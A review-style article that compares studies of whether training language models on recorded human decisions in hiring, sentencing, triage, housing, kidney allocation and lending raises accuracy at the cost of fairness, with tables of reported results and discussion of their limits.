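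The general models' low ratios are not clear evidence of bias. Anzenberg and colleagues removed names and other personal details from the résumés, and they did not test what happens when only race changes. The groups may have applied for different jobs or had different qualifications. Among the nine general models, the correlation between AUC and the racial impact ratio is almost exactly zero, but their AUCs are all between 0.74 and 0.77, a range too narrow to show much about whether fairness changes with accuracy.

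In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models on generated résumés instead of recorded decisions. For each job advertisement, they generated a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements. They then added or removed one to three qualifications to make better and worse versions, so they knew which candidate a model should choose. To test fairness, they made models choose between equally qualified candidates with different names, awards or memberships. An unbiased model would pick candidates from each group half the time.

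Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate of the nine models, choosing the better candidate in 96% of pairs, but it selected some groups more often than others. GPT-5 was almost as accurate, at about 94%, and selected groups at nearly equal rates. Where rates differed, models generally selected women more often than men and Black candidates more often than White ones. Copying employers who discriminate against women and Black applicants would produce the opposite result. Castleman and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias may have overcorrected.

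Models with similar accuracy can also behave very differently when there is no right answer. In another test with software engineering jobs, models could decline to choose. Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the better candidate in 96% and 94% of unequal pairs. When the candidates were equally qualified, Gemini declined to choose 99% of the time and Gemma 37%. Most real comparisons are harder than these because each candidate has some strengths that the other lacks. On real résumés from an online forum, accuracy was about 9 points lower on average.

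In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, a November 2026 audit of newer models, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol with Jev and Laya, two "decision models" that choose among fixed options without writing text. To measure bias, they added a name or a statement of gender, ethnicity or origin to 572 résumés and compared each group's average score with that of a reference group, such as men or White candidates. The table leaves out Laya.

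| Model | AUC | Typical variation when rerun (points out of 100) | Largest average effect of a personal attribute (points) | Significant effects out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.647 | 4.11 | 0.33 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.636 | 1.43 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Jev | 0.632 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 11 |

The largest effects are about the same size in all three models, but counting statistically significant effects makes Jev look biased and the GPT-6 models look unbiased. As in the Chinese sentencing study, the count depends on how much a model's answers vary at random, and Jev's barely change from one run to the next. Ul Haq and colleagues warn that the lack of significant effects in the GPT-6 models does not mean they are unbiased.

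The audit can't show how accuracy relates to bias, because it measured them on different datasets. The 572 résumés had no labels showing who was suitable, so Ul Haq and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,759 other pairs of résumés and jobs. They therefore can't tell whether a model makes more mistakes about one group than another. The three models in the table are also too close in accuracy to rank, and none is much better than guessing.

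Laya always gave the same answer to the same résumé, but its AUC of 0.52 was indistinguishable from chance. Adding a line about the candidate usually lowered that candidate's ranking, whatever the group. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that simple word-matching programs changed their decisions in only 4% to 5% of cases when a résumé's presentation changed, but warns that this stability doesn't make them good at choosing candidates.

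### Sentencing and the judges' average

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study, compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than most of the judges' own sentences were. The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence and use the average as a "conservative benchmark".

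An average removes the differences between individual judges, but it keeps any bias they share. Each judge's sentence can be written as:

sentence = correct sentence + shared bias + individual deviation

Suppose the correct sentence is 36 months, but judges add 6 months for defendants from another province. Their sentences for these defendants average 42 months, with a standard deviation of 12 months. Averaging the sentences of 123 judges reduces the random error to about 12 ÷ √123, or 1.1 months, because harsh and lenient sentences offset each other, but the extra 6 months remain because every judge added them.

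A model that gives a sentence of 42 months matches this benchmark perfectly and reproduces all of the shared bias, while one that gives the correct sentence of 36 months misses the benchmark by 6 months. The biased model is still more accurate than most judges, because its sentence is 6 months from the correct one and a typical judge's is about 13 months away. It gained that accuracy by removing random variation, which left the bias unchanged.

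The Haifa researchers argue that models that beat the judges on this benchmark are closer to any plausible correct sentence. But a model that errs in the same direction as the judges can beat them on the benchmark and still be further from the correct sentence. For example, if the correct sentence is 24 months, the judges average 42 and the model gives 48, the model is 6 months from the average, while a typical judge is 12 months from it. The model is 24 months from the correct sentence, however, and a typical judge is about 22.

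In *LLMs AS SIMULATED JURORS*, Sun, Zappala and colleagues repeated an earlier study of sexual assault cases, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 as mock jurors in place of people. The models were more consistent than human jurors and less likely to convict, but showed the same psychological biases, according to *Large Language Models as Jurors*, NYU Shanghai's summary of the research.

A model that disagrees with judges can also be less biased than they are. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to whether the defendant was described sympathetically, while the judges did the reverse. If sympathy should not affect the appeal, matching the judges more closely would have made GPT-4o's decisions worse.

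Other sentencing studies measure either agreement or disparity, so they can't show how the two are related. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) found a strong correlation between models' predictions and real court sentences. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* found that six models recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants on average.

### What comparisons can show about cause

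Comparing models can disprove a general rule. GPT-5, for example, chose well between candidates without strongly favouring one group, at least on Castleman and colleagues' test. Comparisons can also reveal biases that models probably did not learn by imitating past decisions, such as a preference for groups that employers have historically turned away.

As in the Chinese sentencing study, comparisons between models can't show whether making a particular model more accurate would make it more biased, because the models also differ in their training text, their size and their developers' efforts to reduce bias.

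Such differences can reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and bias. Suppose two developers train their models on the same hospital's triage records. The first model's kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and its net bias against women rises from 3 to 4 pairs in 100. The second model's kappa rises from 0.55 to 0.65, and its net bias rises from 1 to 2 pairs in 100. Someone who compares only the trained models will find that the more accurate one has half the bias, even though training made both models more accurate and more biased.

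## Experiments that train language models on recorded decisions

Comparing one model before and after training, or training it with and without a piece of information, is a more direct test than comparing different models. Only a few experiments do this, and their results differ. Training one model on the housing placements of homeless people widened the gaps between groups, while training another on nurses' triage decisions made it much less sensitive to facts such as a child's housing. In a third experiment, removing patients' sex from the files closed the gap between men and women without reducing agreement with the nurses.

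### Training a model on the Bordeaux nurses

Guerra-Adames and colleagues used records of 144,888 emergency visits to Bordeaux University Hospital between 2016 and 2021, half for training and half for testing. Each record contained the patient's details, vital signs and notes, along with the triage nurse's sex, experience and training. Of the models they trained, Mistral NeMo had the highest weighted kappa, 0.718. A version of MedGemma more than twice its size reached 0.715, and a simple word-counting method reached 0.501.

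To test for bias, another language model rewrote every test file with the patient's sex reversed. It changed the sex field, pronouns and other gendered words and left the medical facts alone. The researchers had already removed cases that would make no sense with the other sex, such as pregnancies. Two reviewers checked 750 of the rewritten files, including some from a US hospital, and classed none as failures. Mistral NeMo then rated both versions of each case:

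| Change to the file | Rating became less urgent | Rating became more urgent | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male to female | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 points less urgent |
| Female to male | 3.8% | 4.6% | 0.8 points more urgent |

Across all pairs, the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely to get the less urgent rating. The rating changed in 8.4% of pairs, but most of the changes cancelled out, leaving an average difference between the versions of about a hundredth of a triage level.

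The researchers repeated the procedure on 76,432 visits from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital. A new model trained on half of these visits showed a gap of 2.2 points in the same direction. This model agreed less closely with the nurses (kappa 0.603), and its rating changed in 28% of pairs.

Swapping in both directions is important because rewriting a file can itself change the rating. In one version of the Bordeaux test, the researchers deleted the sex field and swapped only the wording of the notes. Ratings became more urgent by a net 10.3 points when the notes were changed from male to female, and by 12.3 points when they were changed from female to male. A test that made only the first change would have suggested a strong bias in favour of women. If rewriting has the same effect in both directions, taking half the difference between the two results removes that effect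 and leaves the female version about 1 point less likely to be rated urgent.

### Did the bias come from the nurses?

Anyone with the files can change a patient's sex and rerun a model that imitates the nurse, which is impossible with the nurse's own decision. Guerra-Adames and colleagues therefore propose using fine-tuned models as "bias mirrors" to detect unfairness in recorded decisions, and suggest that the method would also work for hiring, university admissions and sentencing.

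This works only if the bias comes from the records and not from the model's earlier training. The researchers checked this with CHUBert, a much smaller model that they trained from scratch on Bordeaux hospital files alone, so any bias it has must come from those files. Its results imply a gap of about 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 for Mistral NeMo. CHUBert's agreement with the nurses was also lower, with a kappa of 0.634, so the model that matched the records more closely was more biased. However, the difference in bias is borderline, and the two models differ in size and design as well as in accuracy.

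Differences by the nurse's sex provide further evidence. In files where the nurse was a woman, changing the patient from male to female lowered the urgency by a net 1.6 points, and changing the patient from female to male raised it by 1.0. In files where the nurse was a man, both effects were close to zero. Random quirks of the model are unlikely to produce this pattern. But men had triaged fewer than a quarter of these patients, so the estimates for male nurses are less precise.

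Even so, a biased model doesn't prove that the nurses were biased. Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that the gap cannot reflect differences in how ill men and women are, because both versions of a file describe the same case. The test does compare identical cases, but the model learned from records of different men and women, who may have differed in ways the files don't show. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have files that are identical except for sex, and the nurse sees that 60 of the men and 40 of the women are pale and sweating. The nurse rates those patients level 2 and everyone else level 3, regardless of sex. If the files don't mention how patients looked, the model that best matches the nurse's ratings rates all the men level 2 and all the women level 3. Swapping the sex in a file would then always change the model's rating, although the nurse treated everyone fairly.

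The size of the gap is also hard to interpret because the model gives only its most likely answer. As in the bank example, if the nurses had rated a random 20% of women unfairly, the model would not repeat those ratings and the test would miss them. But if the nurses gave level 3 to 49% of men and 51% of women with the same file, the test would show a difference in every pair. The 1.1-point gap therefore does not estimate how many women the nurses underrated. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each level would be more informative, provided those probabilities are accurate.

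The researchers describe the work as a feasibility study that produces hypotheses, and say it doesn't measure how nurses behave at the bedside. The files leave out cues such as tone of voice and visible distress, and the model may exaggerate or distort the patterns it learned. As a next step, they recommend having clinicians triage the original and swapped files again without knowing the patient's sex.

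### Removing sex from the files

Guerra-Adames and colleagues also trained a model on the Boston data with the patients' sex removed. They deleted the sex field and had a language model replace gendered words in the notes with neutral ones.

| Boston model | Average gap between men and women (triage levels) | Agreement with nurses (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with sex | 0.033 | 0.603 |
| Trained without sex | 0.0005 | 0.627 |

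The original model rated men's cases as slightly more urgent than women's on average, and the gap disappeared when the researchers removed patients' sex from the data. Some of the gap could have remained, since other details in a medical file often reveal a patient's sex. But the comparison was between real men and women who may have had different illnesses, so part of the original gap may have been justified.

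Agreement with the nurses did not fall, probably because the patient's sex had affected few ratings. The small rise in kappa is weak evidence that removing sex improved the model, because the researchers trained each model only once and results vary between training runs. The rewriting may also have made the notes easier to learn from. The researchers did not repeat this experiment on the Bordeaux data.

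### Children's triage

Training on nurses' decisions can also make a model less sensitive to personal details. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 visits to a US children's hospital and 245 practice cases from the ESI handbook. Before training, the model disagreed with the nurses in 52% of test cases. Training reduced that rate substantially, and the trained model matched the nurses' decisions better than GPT-4o did.

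For its audit, the team added phrases about a child's background to 352 cases. Training reduced the share of ratings that changed with race or language from 19% to under 5%. For each pair of opposite phrases, the table shows how much more often, on balance, the first phrase raised the urgency than the second, in percentage points.

| Phrases compared | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
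| Unstable housing or homeless, and stable housing | 30.7 | 3.7 |
| Low-income area, and high-income area | 18.2 | 3.4 |
| Needs an interpreter, and speaks English | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Uninsured, and commercially insured | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| Black, and White | −0.3 | 1.1 |

The untrained model had a strong tendency to treat disadvantaged children as more urgent, and training removed most of it. The difference between Black and White children was small before and after training. After training, none of these differences exceeded 16 of the 352 cases.

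The trained model still responded to added text that described serious symptoms. When Aljohani and colleagues added that the child was having a seizure, the untrained model raised the urgency in 86% of cases and the trained model in all of them. When they added severe pain, the untrained model raised it in 64% of cases and the trained model in 90%.

In this study, closer agreement with the record went together with less sensitivity to irrelevant facts. The nurses may still have been unfair. The training cases were short clinical summaries based on fields such as symptoms, vital signs and medical history, and the researchers list no field for race, insurance or housing. If the nurses had treated uninsured children worse, the model would have had little chance to learn it. In Bordeaux, by contrast, every file stated the patient's sex. Both results are consistent with the theory that a model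 copies unfair treatment when something in the file predicts it.

### Housing placement

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) shows the clearest conflict between accuracy and fairness. The study used records from 2019 to 2021 on 471 clients of a nonprofit that works with homeless people. The models predicted the best placement each client reached: the streets, a temporary place such as a hospital, a shelter or transitional housing, or permanent supportive housing.

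This label only partly reflects a decision, because a placement also depends on what housing is available, how landlords behave and whether the client accepts help.

The researchers measured fairness by true positive rates. For each placement level, they calculated the rate for all clients and for each group (men and women, and White, Black and other clients). The mean gap is the average difference between the group rates and the overall rate.

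| Model | Accuracy | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, zero-shot | 23% | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Llama 70B, zero-shot with casenote summaries | 31% | 0.039 | 0.109 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 70% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned with casenote summaries | 69% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Random forest | 61% | 0.071 | 0.174 |

Fine-tuning tripled the accuracy and increased the mean gap sixfold, which Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou call a clear trade-off between performance and fairness. The fine-tuned model was particularly bad at identifying women's placements. The researchers attribute this to the data containing about four times as many men as women, but adding artificial records of women to even out the numbers did not consistently help.

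The zero-shot model's small gap is weak evidence of fairness, because a model that predicts "shelter" for everyone would have no gaps at all. The zero-shot models tended to predict shelter or transitional housing, and 23% accuracy is no better than picking one of four levels at random. Part of the increase in the gap may therefore come from the model starting to distinguish between clients.

The random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, had the same mean gap as the fine-tuned language model but was less accurate. So the disparity is not unique to language models. With summaries of the outreach workers' notes, the fine-tuned model was more accurate and fairer than the random forest. The summaries may have added information about clients whom the basic data described poorly, although the study doesn't test this.

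All these comparisons use a test set of only about 71 people (15% of 471 clients), so the difference between 70% and 69% accuracy is about one client. Roughly 14 of the 71 would have been women. If five of them reached a particular placement level, one extra correct prediction would change the women's true positive rate for that level by 20 percentage points. The gaps are also unstable. The fine-tuned model with summaries stayed at 69% accuracy when the researchers told it which feature was the most predictive, but its largest gap rose from 0.097 to 0.470. The experiment is a good reason to check for widening gaps after fine-tuning, but it can't establish how large they are.

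### Kidney allocation

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues had models choose which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The data came from 132 people who had each made 40 such choices. The researchers trained four models on 30 of each person's choices and tested them on the other 10.

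Before training, the models matched people's choices in 54% to 58% of cases, only slightly better than a coin toss. After training, they matched 69% to 77%. The most accurate model, Qwen-3-14B, did about as well as a simple decision tree trained on the same data.

Training shifted two of the models' preferences towards those of the 132 people. The untrained models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did, and the trained models did so at close to the human rate. Training also made the models less likely to choose the patient with fewer dependents. The models now imitated people better, but whether they became fairer depends on whether drinking habits and dependents should count at all. Someone who thinks every patient has an equal claim would say training made the models worse. The study doesn't measure disparities between groups such as women and men, so it can't show a trade-off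 between accuracy and that kind of fairness.

The study does show that a model can match people's overall behaviour without matching their individual decisions. In another version of the experiment, people could choose to flip a coin. The models never chose this option before training but often did afterwards. However, more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they didn't flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Similarly, a trained model could reproduce a court's average disparity while recommending harsh treatment for the wrong defendants.

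### Courts, credit and hiring

Few experiments on court, credit or hiring data report both accuracy and disparity. Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *IBPS*, trained a language model on 150,430 bail judgments from Indian High Courts. They emphasise its accuracy and the quality of its explanations rather than disparities between groups. Their data include the defendant's age, health and time in custody, so a test could change one fact at a time.

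In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a small legal language model, to identify which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights applied to a case. They used 9,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers call the labels "alleged violations", so they may not record what the judges decided.

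They compared ordinary training with training that also pushed apart the model's representations of opposite words linked to stereotypes about warmth and competence. The aim was to reduce bias, but it had almost no effect:

| Measure, averaged over five training runs | Ordinary training | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (macro F1) | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Gap in prediction rates, gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
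| Gap in prediction rates, ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |

Macro F1 combines missed labels and false alarms and gives each of the ten articles equal weight. In the first training run, accuracy was about 0.013 higher with the penalty, but ordinary training did better in four of the five runs. Experiments that train each model only once, including the one that removed sex from the Boston files, could therefore give misleading results.

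The test for disparity was also rough. El Kacemi and colleagues assigned cases to groups by searching for keywords, which put 931 of the 1,000 test cases in the protected gender group and only 69 in the other.

In lending, *Accept or Deny?* (2025) reports that the only tested model with financial fine-tuning had the largest gap in true positive rates on loan data from Ghana. The paper warns that such training could amplify historical gender bias, but comparing the model with other models can't show that the training caused the gap. The hiring comparison by Anzenberg and colleagues has the same weakness because it didn't include an untrained version of Match Score.

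In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic measurements, although their labels are outcomes rather than decisions. They trained GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, reoffended or defaulted on a debt. For comparison, they gave a model without this training a few example cases in its instructions, mostly chosen to reduce bias.

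Models trained on data that the researchers had altered to reduce bias were 11% more accurate than the untrained model, and their gap in selection rates was 42% smaller. Compared with models trained on the original data, they were about 2% less accurate and their gap was about 40% smaller. These figures imply that training on the original data raised accuracy by roughly 14% and left the gap almost unchanged, so altering the data accounted for nearly all of the improvement in fairness.

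Results differed widely between methods, which the averages don't show. When GPT-4o-mini predicted incomes, ordinary training gave 87.1% accuracy and a gap of 0.168 between men and women. One way of altering the data reduced the gap to 0.133 and accuracy to 86.7%. Another reduced the gap to 0.017, but accuracy fell to 78.7%. This second method reduced the gap largely because the model lost the ability to tell high earners from low earners. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 57%, and giving everyone the same answer would score 50%.

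### When accuracy and fairness moved together

The table compares the experiments. Accuracy means agreement with whatever label the researchers used.

| Experiment | What changed | Accuracy | Disparity or counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux triage, Guerra-Adames and colleagues | A small model trained from scratch, replaced by a large fine-tuned one | κ rose from 0.634 to 0.718 | Sex-swap gap rose from about 0.7 to 1.1 points |
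| Boston triage, Guerra-Adames and colleagues | Sex removed before training | κ rose from 0.603 to 0.627 | Gap between men and women fell from 0.033 levels to almost zero |
| Children's triage, Aljohani and colleagues | Training on nurses' decisions | Rose substantially | Ratings changed by race or language fell from 19% to under 5% |
| Housing, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou | Training on placements | Rose from 23% to 70% | Mean gap rose from 0.012 to 0.071 |
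| Housing, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou | Summaries added to the trained model | Fell from 70% to 69% | Mean gap fell from 0.071 to 0.021 |
| Kidneys, Dickerson and colleagues | Training on people's choices | Rose from 54–58% to 69–77% | Not measured |
| Human rights cases, El Kacemi and colleagues | Penalty added during training | No clear change | No clear change |
| Income, reoffending and default, Li and colleagues | Training data altered to reduce bias | Fell by about 2% | Gap in selection rates fell by about 40% |

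Accuracy and fairness clearly improved together only in children's triage, where the training data contained little information about the personal details in the test. In the Boston triage data and the housing data with summaries, fairness improved while accuracy stayed about the same. When the housing model learned from placements, accuracy rose but fairness got worse, and the same may have happened in Bordeaux. In both cases, the files included the personal attribute in question.

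This pattern suggests that the contents of the files matter more than training itself, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. A better test would train the same model on one set of decisions, several times with the personal attribute and several times without it. The staged test suggested for court sentences could also be run on children's triage, because Aljohani and colleagues trained their model in ten stages of about 11,700 cases and saved a copy after each one. Researchers could also add a known bias to some of the labels, such as lowering the urgency of every patient from one district, and measure how much of it the model learns.

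## Experiments that change the instructions, the reasoning or the later training

Researchers can change how a model treats different groups without training it on recorded decisions. They can reword the question, adjust the model's internal calculations, or give less weight to answers that rest on biased reasoning. Some of these changes reduced disparities with no measurable loss of accuracy. Researchers traced disparities in hiring to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so biased decisions can come from sources other than biased records.

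### Who is likely to be chosen, and who should be

If employers discriminate, the person they will choose can differ from the person they should choose. An accurate prediction therefore agrees with the record, but a good recommendation may contradict it. Many studies don't clearly separate the two tasks. Hu and colleagues, for example, told models to act as judges but scored them by how close their answers were to the courts' sentences.

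*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models answer differently when asked what is likely to happen and what should happen. The researchers generated 697 scenarios in hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each scenario has two people with identical qualifications or circumstances, one from a historically advantaged group (usually a White man) and one from a disadvantaged group (such as a Black working-class woman). The researchers asked the two questions in separate queries, and another model classified each answer as treating the two people equally or favouring one of them.

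The benchmark's main score is the difference between two percentages:

separation = share of equal answers to "should" − share of equal answers to "likely"

A model scores 1 if it always predicts unequal treatment and always recommends equal treatment.

| Model and domain | Equal answers to "should" | Equal answers to "likely" | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, criminal justice | 100% | 5% | 0.95 |
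| Claude Opus 4.6, hiring | 15% | 3% | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average of six domains | 71% | 18% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5, criminal justice | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5, hiring | 56% | 100% | −0.44 |
| GPT-5.5, average of six domains | 84% | 98% | −0.14 |

The results for Opus in criminal justice suggest that a model can learn to predict disparities between groups in court decisions without recommending them, at least when the question makes clear whether the user wants a prediction or a recommendation.

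A model can have a low separation score without being unfair. GPT-5.5 recommended equal treatment more often than Opus did, but its score is low because it also predicted equal treatment almost every time. That would make it a poor guide to what biased employers do. Its score is negative because the "should" prompt in hiring and housing included an instruction to select one candidate, and the "likely" prompt did not. When Bhargava and colleagues removed this instruction, GPT-5.5's average rose to 0.02.

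The order of the candidates had a large effect on forced choices. The main test always put the advantaged candidate first, so the researchers reran it with the order reversed. They scored each unequal answer as +1 if it favoured the advantaged candidate and −1 if it favoured the other. In hiring, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged +0.68 when the advantaged candidate came first and −0.91 when that candidate came second. The two effects can be separated:

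effect of group = (0.68 − 0.91) ÷ 2 ≈ −0.11

effect of order = (0.68 + 0.91) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.80

Sonnet mostly chose whoever came first, and otherwise slightly favoured the disadvantaged candidate. All six models showed this pattern in hiring. With only the first order, Sonnet would appear strongly biased towards advantaged candidates. The separation scores were less sensitive to order, changing by at most 0.15, because they count only whether an answer is equal.

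The benchmark doesn't compare predictions with real decisions. When Opus predicted unequal results in education, it usually predicted that the disadvantaged person would do better, but the separation score counts this the same as predicting discrimination. The score also depends on wording, and in a simplified version of the test, deleting the word "likely" cut GPT-OSS 120B's score from 0.51 to 0.06.

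A model's harshness can also depend on whether its training labels record facts or judgments. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (2023), Balagopalan and colleagues compared models trained on factual labels, such as whether a dog looks aggressive, with models trained on people's judgments of whether the dog violated a rule, such as a ban on aggressive dogs. The models trained on factual labels judged violations more harshly. Suppose people say that 40 of 100 dogs look aggressive but that only 25 break the rule. A model that learns the first label and applies the rule mechanically will find 15 more violations than people did, even though every label is accurate. Replacing officials' judgments with factual labels could therefore remove some bias and still produce a model that is too harsh.

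### One sentence in a mortgage prompt

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested whether instructing a model to be unbiased works. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for each combination of race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

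The model recommended approval for 96% of White applicants and 87% of Black applicants with otherwise identical applications. A Black applicant would have needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a White applicant. The researchers then repeated the test with the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question.

| Disadvantage for Black applicants, in percentage points | Original prompt | With the instruction |
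|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, average credit score | 8.5 | About 0 |
| Approval rate, low credit score (654) | 13.3 | About 0 |
| Interest rate, average credit score | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Interest rate, low credit score (654) | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The approval gap closed because the model approved more Black applicants, while the approval rate for White applicants hardly changed. Interest rates fell for both groups, by about 0.11 points for White applicants and 0.32 for Black applicants. An instruction to comply with fair lending laws was less effective, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap.

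Lenders are unlikely to give a model an applicant's race, but the model can respond to proxies for it. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the applicant's race with a distinctively Black or White name, the approval gap was 1.3 points and the interest rate gap was 0.10 points. Deleting the race field would not guarantee equal treatment, although removing sex markers before training closed the gap in the Boston triage data.

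The gap also varied widely between models. An early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, while GPT-4 approved 87% of both. Bowen and colleagues tested the instruction only on GPT-4 Turbo, so its effect on the other models is unknown.

### Did removing the gap reduce agreement with lenders?

Bowen and colleagues compared the model with real lenders only when the prompt gave no information about race, and they did not measure whether the instruction changed the model's agreement with those lenders.

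That comparison used 1,000 approved loans with the borrowers' real credit scores. The model's suggested interest rates rose with the rates lenders had charged, relative to the market rate at the time. The published regression implies a correlation of roughly 0.4. In an earlier version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), the model's approval decisions matched the lenders' in 92.3% of cases. Approving every application would have produced about the same match rate, because the lenders approved 92% of them. The model recommended denial for only 34% of the applicants whom lenders had rejected.

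Another part of the study suggests that removing the gap would not have reduced agreement. The researchers compared the interest rates of Black borrowers and other borrowers after accounting for credit score, debt relative to income and loan size relative to the property's value. Real lenders charged Black borrowers 0.03 percentage points more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model suggested rates that were 0.06 points higher for Black borrowers when the prompt omitted race, which was also not significant, and 0.43 points higher when the prompt stated race.

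Telling the model the borrower's race therefore made its racial gap much larger than the lenders' gap. If an instruction removed most of this extra penalty, the model's rates for Black borrowers would probably move closer to the lenders'. But the overall correlation might barely change, because the published averages imply that only about 55 of the 1,000 borrowers were Black.

The extra penalty also doesn't appear to reflect risk. Black borrowers were about as likely as others to fall behind on their payments, although the sample had so few of them that the estimate is imprecise. The data leave out rejected applicants, so they can't show whether lenders approved loans fairly. For the loans in the sample, the racial gap looks like an error that made the model less fair and less accurate.

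### Is an instruction enough?

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) argue that instructions alone are not enough. They gave five open models 197 simulated mortgage applications and changed only the applicant's race. With the full application in the prompt, every model charged Black applicants more on average, by 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points.

Cook and Kazinnik argue indirectly against relying on instructions. They compared the models' internal activity when only the applicant's race changed. In Mistral 7B, the smallest model, race affected both early and late stages of the calculation when the task was to set an interest rate. They conclude that bias is deeply embedded and that an instruction may mask it without removing it. But their main experiments don't include an instruction to be unbiased, so the results don't contradict the finding that such an instruction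 worked on GPT-4 Turbo.

Instructions can affect racial gaps in odd ways. When the prompt gave only the applicant's credit score and described the model as a White loan officer, Mistral charged Black applicants 0.31 points more than White applicants. When the prompt described it as a Black loan officer, it charged them 0.37 points less. With the full application, the gaps were 0.14 points for the White officer and 0.07 points for the Black officer, both against Black applicants. A lender could therefore change the racial gap by accident when rewording a prompt for another reason.

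Whether masking matters depends on how the lender uses the model. If the instruction removes the gap in every situation the lender will encounter, applicants receive equal treatment whatever happens inside the model. But the gap could return in a situation nobody tested, such as when the model writes a summary for a human loan officer instead of recommending a rate.

As an alternative, Cook and Kazinnik adjusted the models' internal activity with a control vector:

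1. Write pairs of sentences that differ only in race, such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence about a White man.
2. Run both sentences through the model and record the difference in its internal activity at each layer.
3. Combine the differences from many pairs into one direction that represents race.
4. When the model assesses an applicant, add or subtract a multiple of this direction at each layer.
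5. Try several multiples and keep the one that gives the smallest difference between Black and White applicants.

The method reduced the average gap in interest rates by about a third across models and prompts. With full applications that stated race, the gap fell from 0.32 to 0.10 points in the larger Llama model and from 0.14 to 0.04 in Mistral, but it hardly changed in the smaller Llama model. Cook and Kazinnik appear to have chosen the multiple using the same applicants on whom they measured the improvement, so the reductions may be smaller for new applicants.

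They report that the method did not impair the models' overall performance. However, the "mean absolute error" in their results is the size of the racial gap, so it doesn't show whether the adjusted interest rates were still sensible. They also adjusted the model for only one group at a time. In one example, they raised White applicants' interest rates to match the higher rates that Black applicants received. This equalizes the rates by making White applicants worse off, and it requires the lender to know each applicant's race and process the two groups differently.

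### How later training changed hiring decisions

After pre-training, developers train a language model further on selected examples and human preferences, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared models before and after this later training. They tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 US occupations, stating each candidate's sex, race and disability status.

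Ten of the models were available in versions from before and after the later training. The table shows how much more or less often these models selected a member of the first group than an otherwise identical member of the second. These figures are calculated from the published changes. The last column comes from earlier experiments in which researchers sent applications to real employers.

| Groups compared | Before later training | After later training | Human employers |
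|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 3% more | 13% more | 4% more |
| Black and White candidates | 2% more | 10% more | 32% less |
| Disabled and non-disabled candidates | 3% less | 8% less | 41% less |

Simple copying of past hiring decisions can't explain the results for race, because these models selected Black candidates more often, and a model that copied employers would select them less often. The timing is also evidence against copying. The effects were small when the models had been trained only on huge amounts of human writing, and they grew when developers trained the models to behave as assistants.

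The results for women and disabled candidates are less conclusive, because the models and human employers both favour women and penalise disabled candidates. Copying may have contributed to this, but the models' preference for women was stronger than employers' and their penalty for disabled candidates was much smaller. The comparison is approximate, since the human experiments measured replies to job applications and the models chose among invented profiles.

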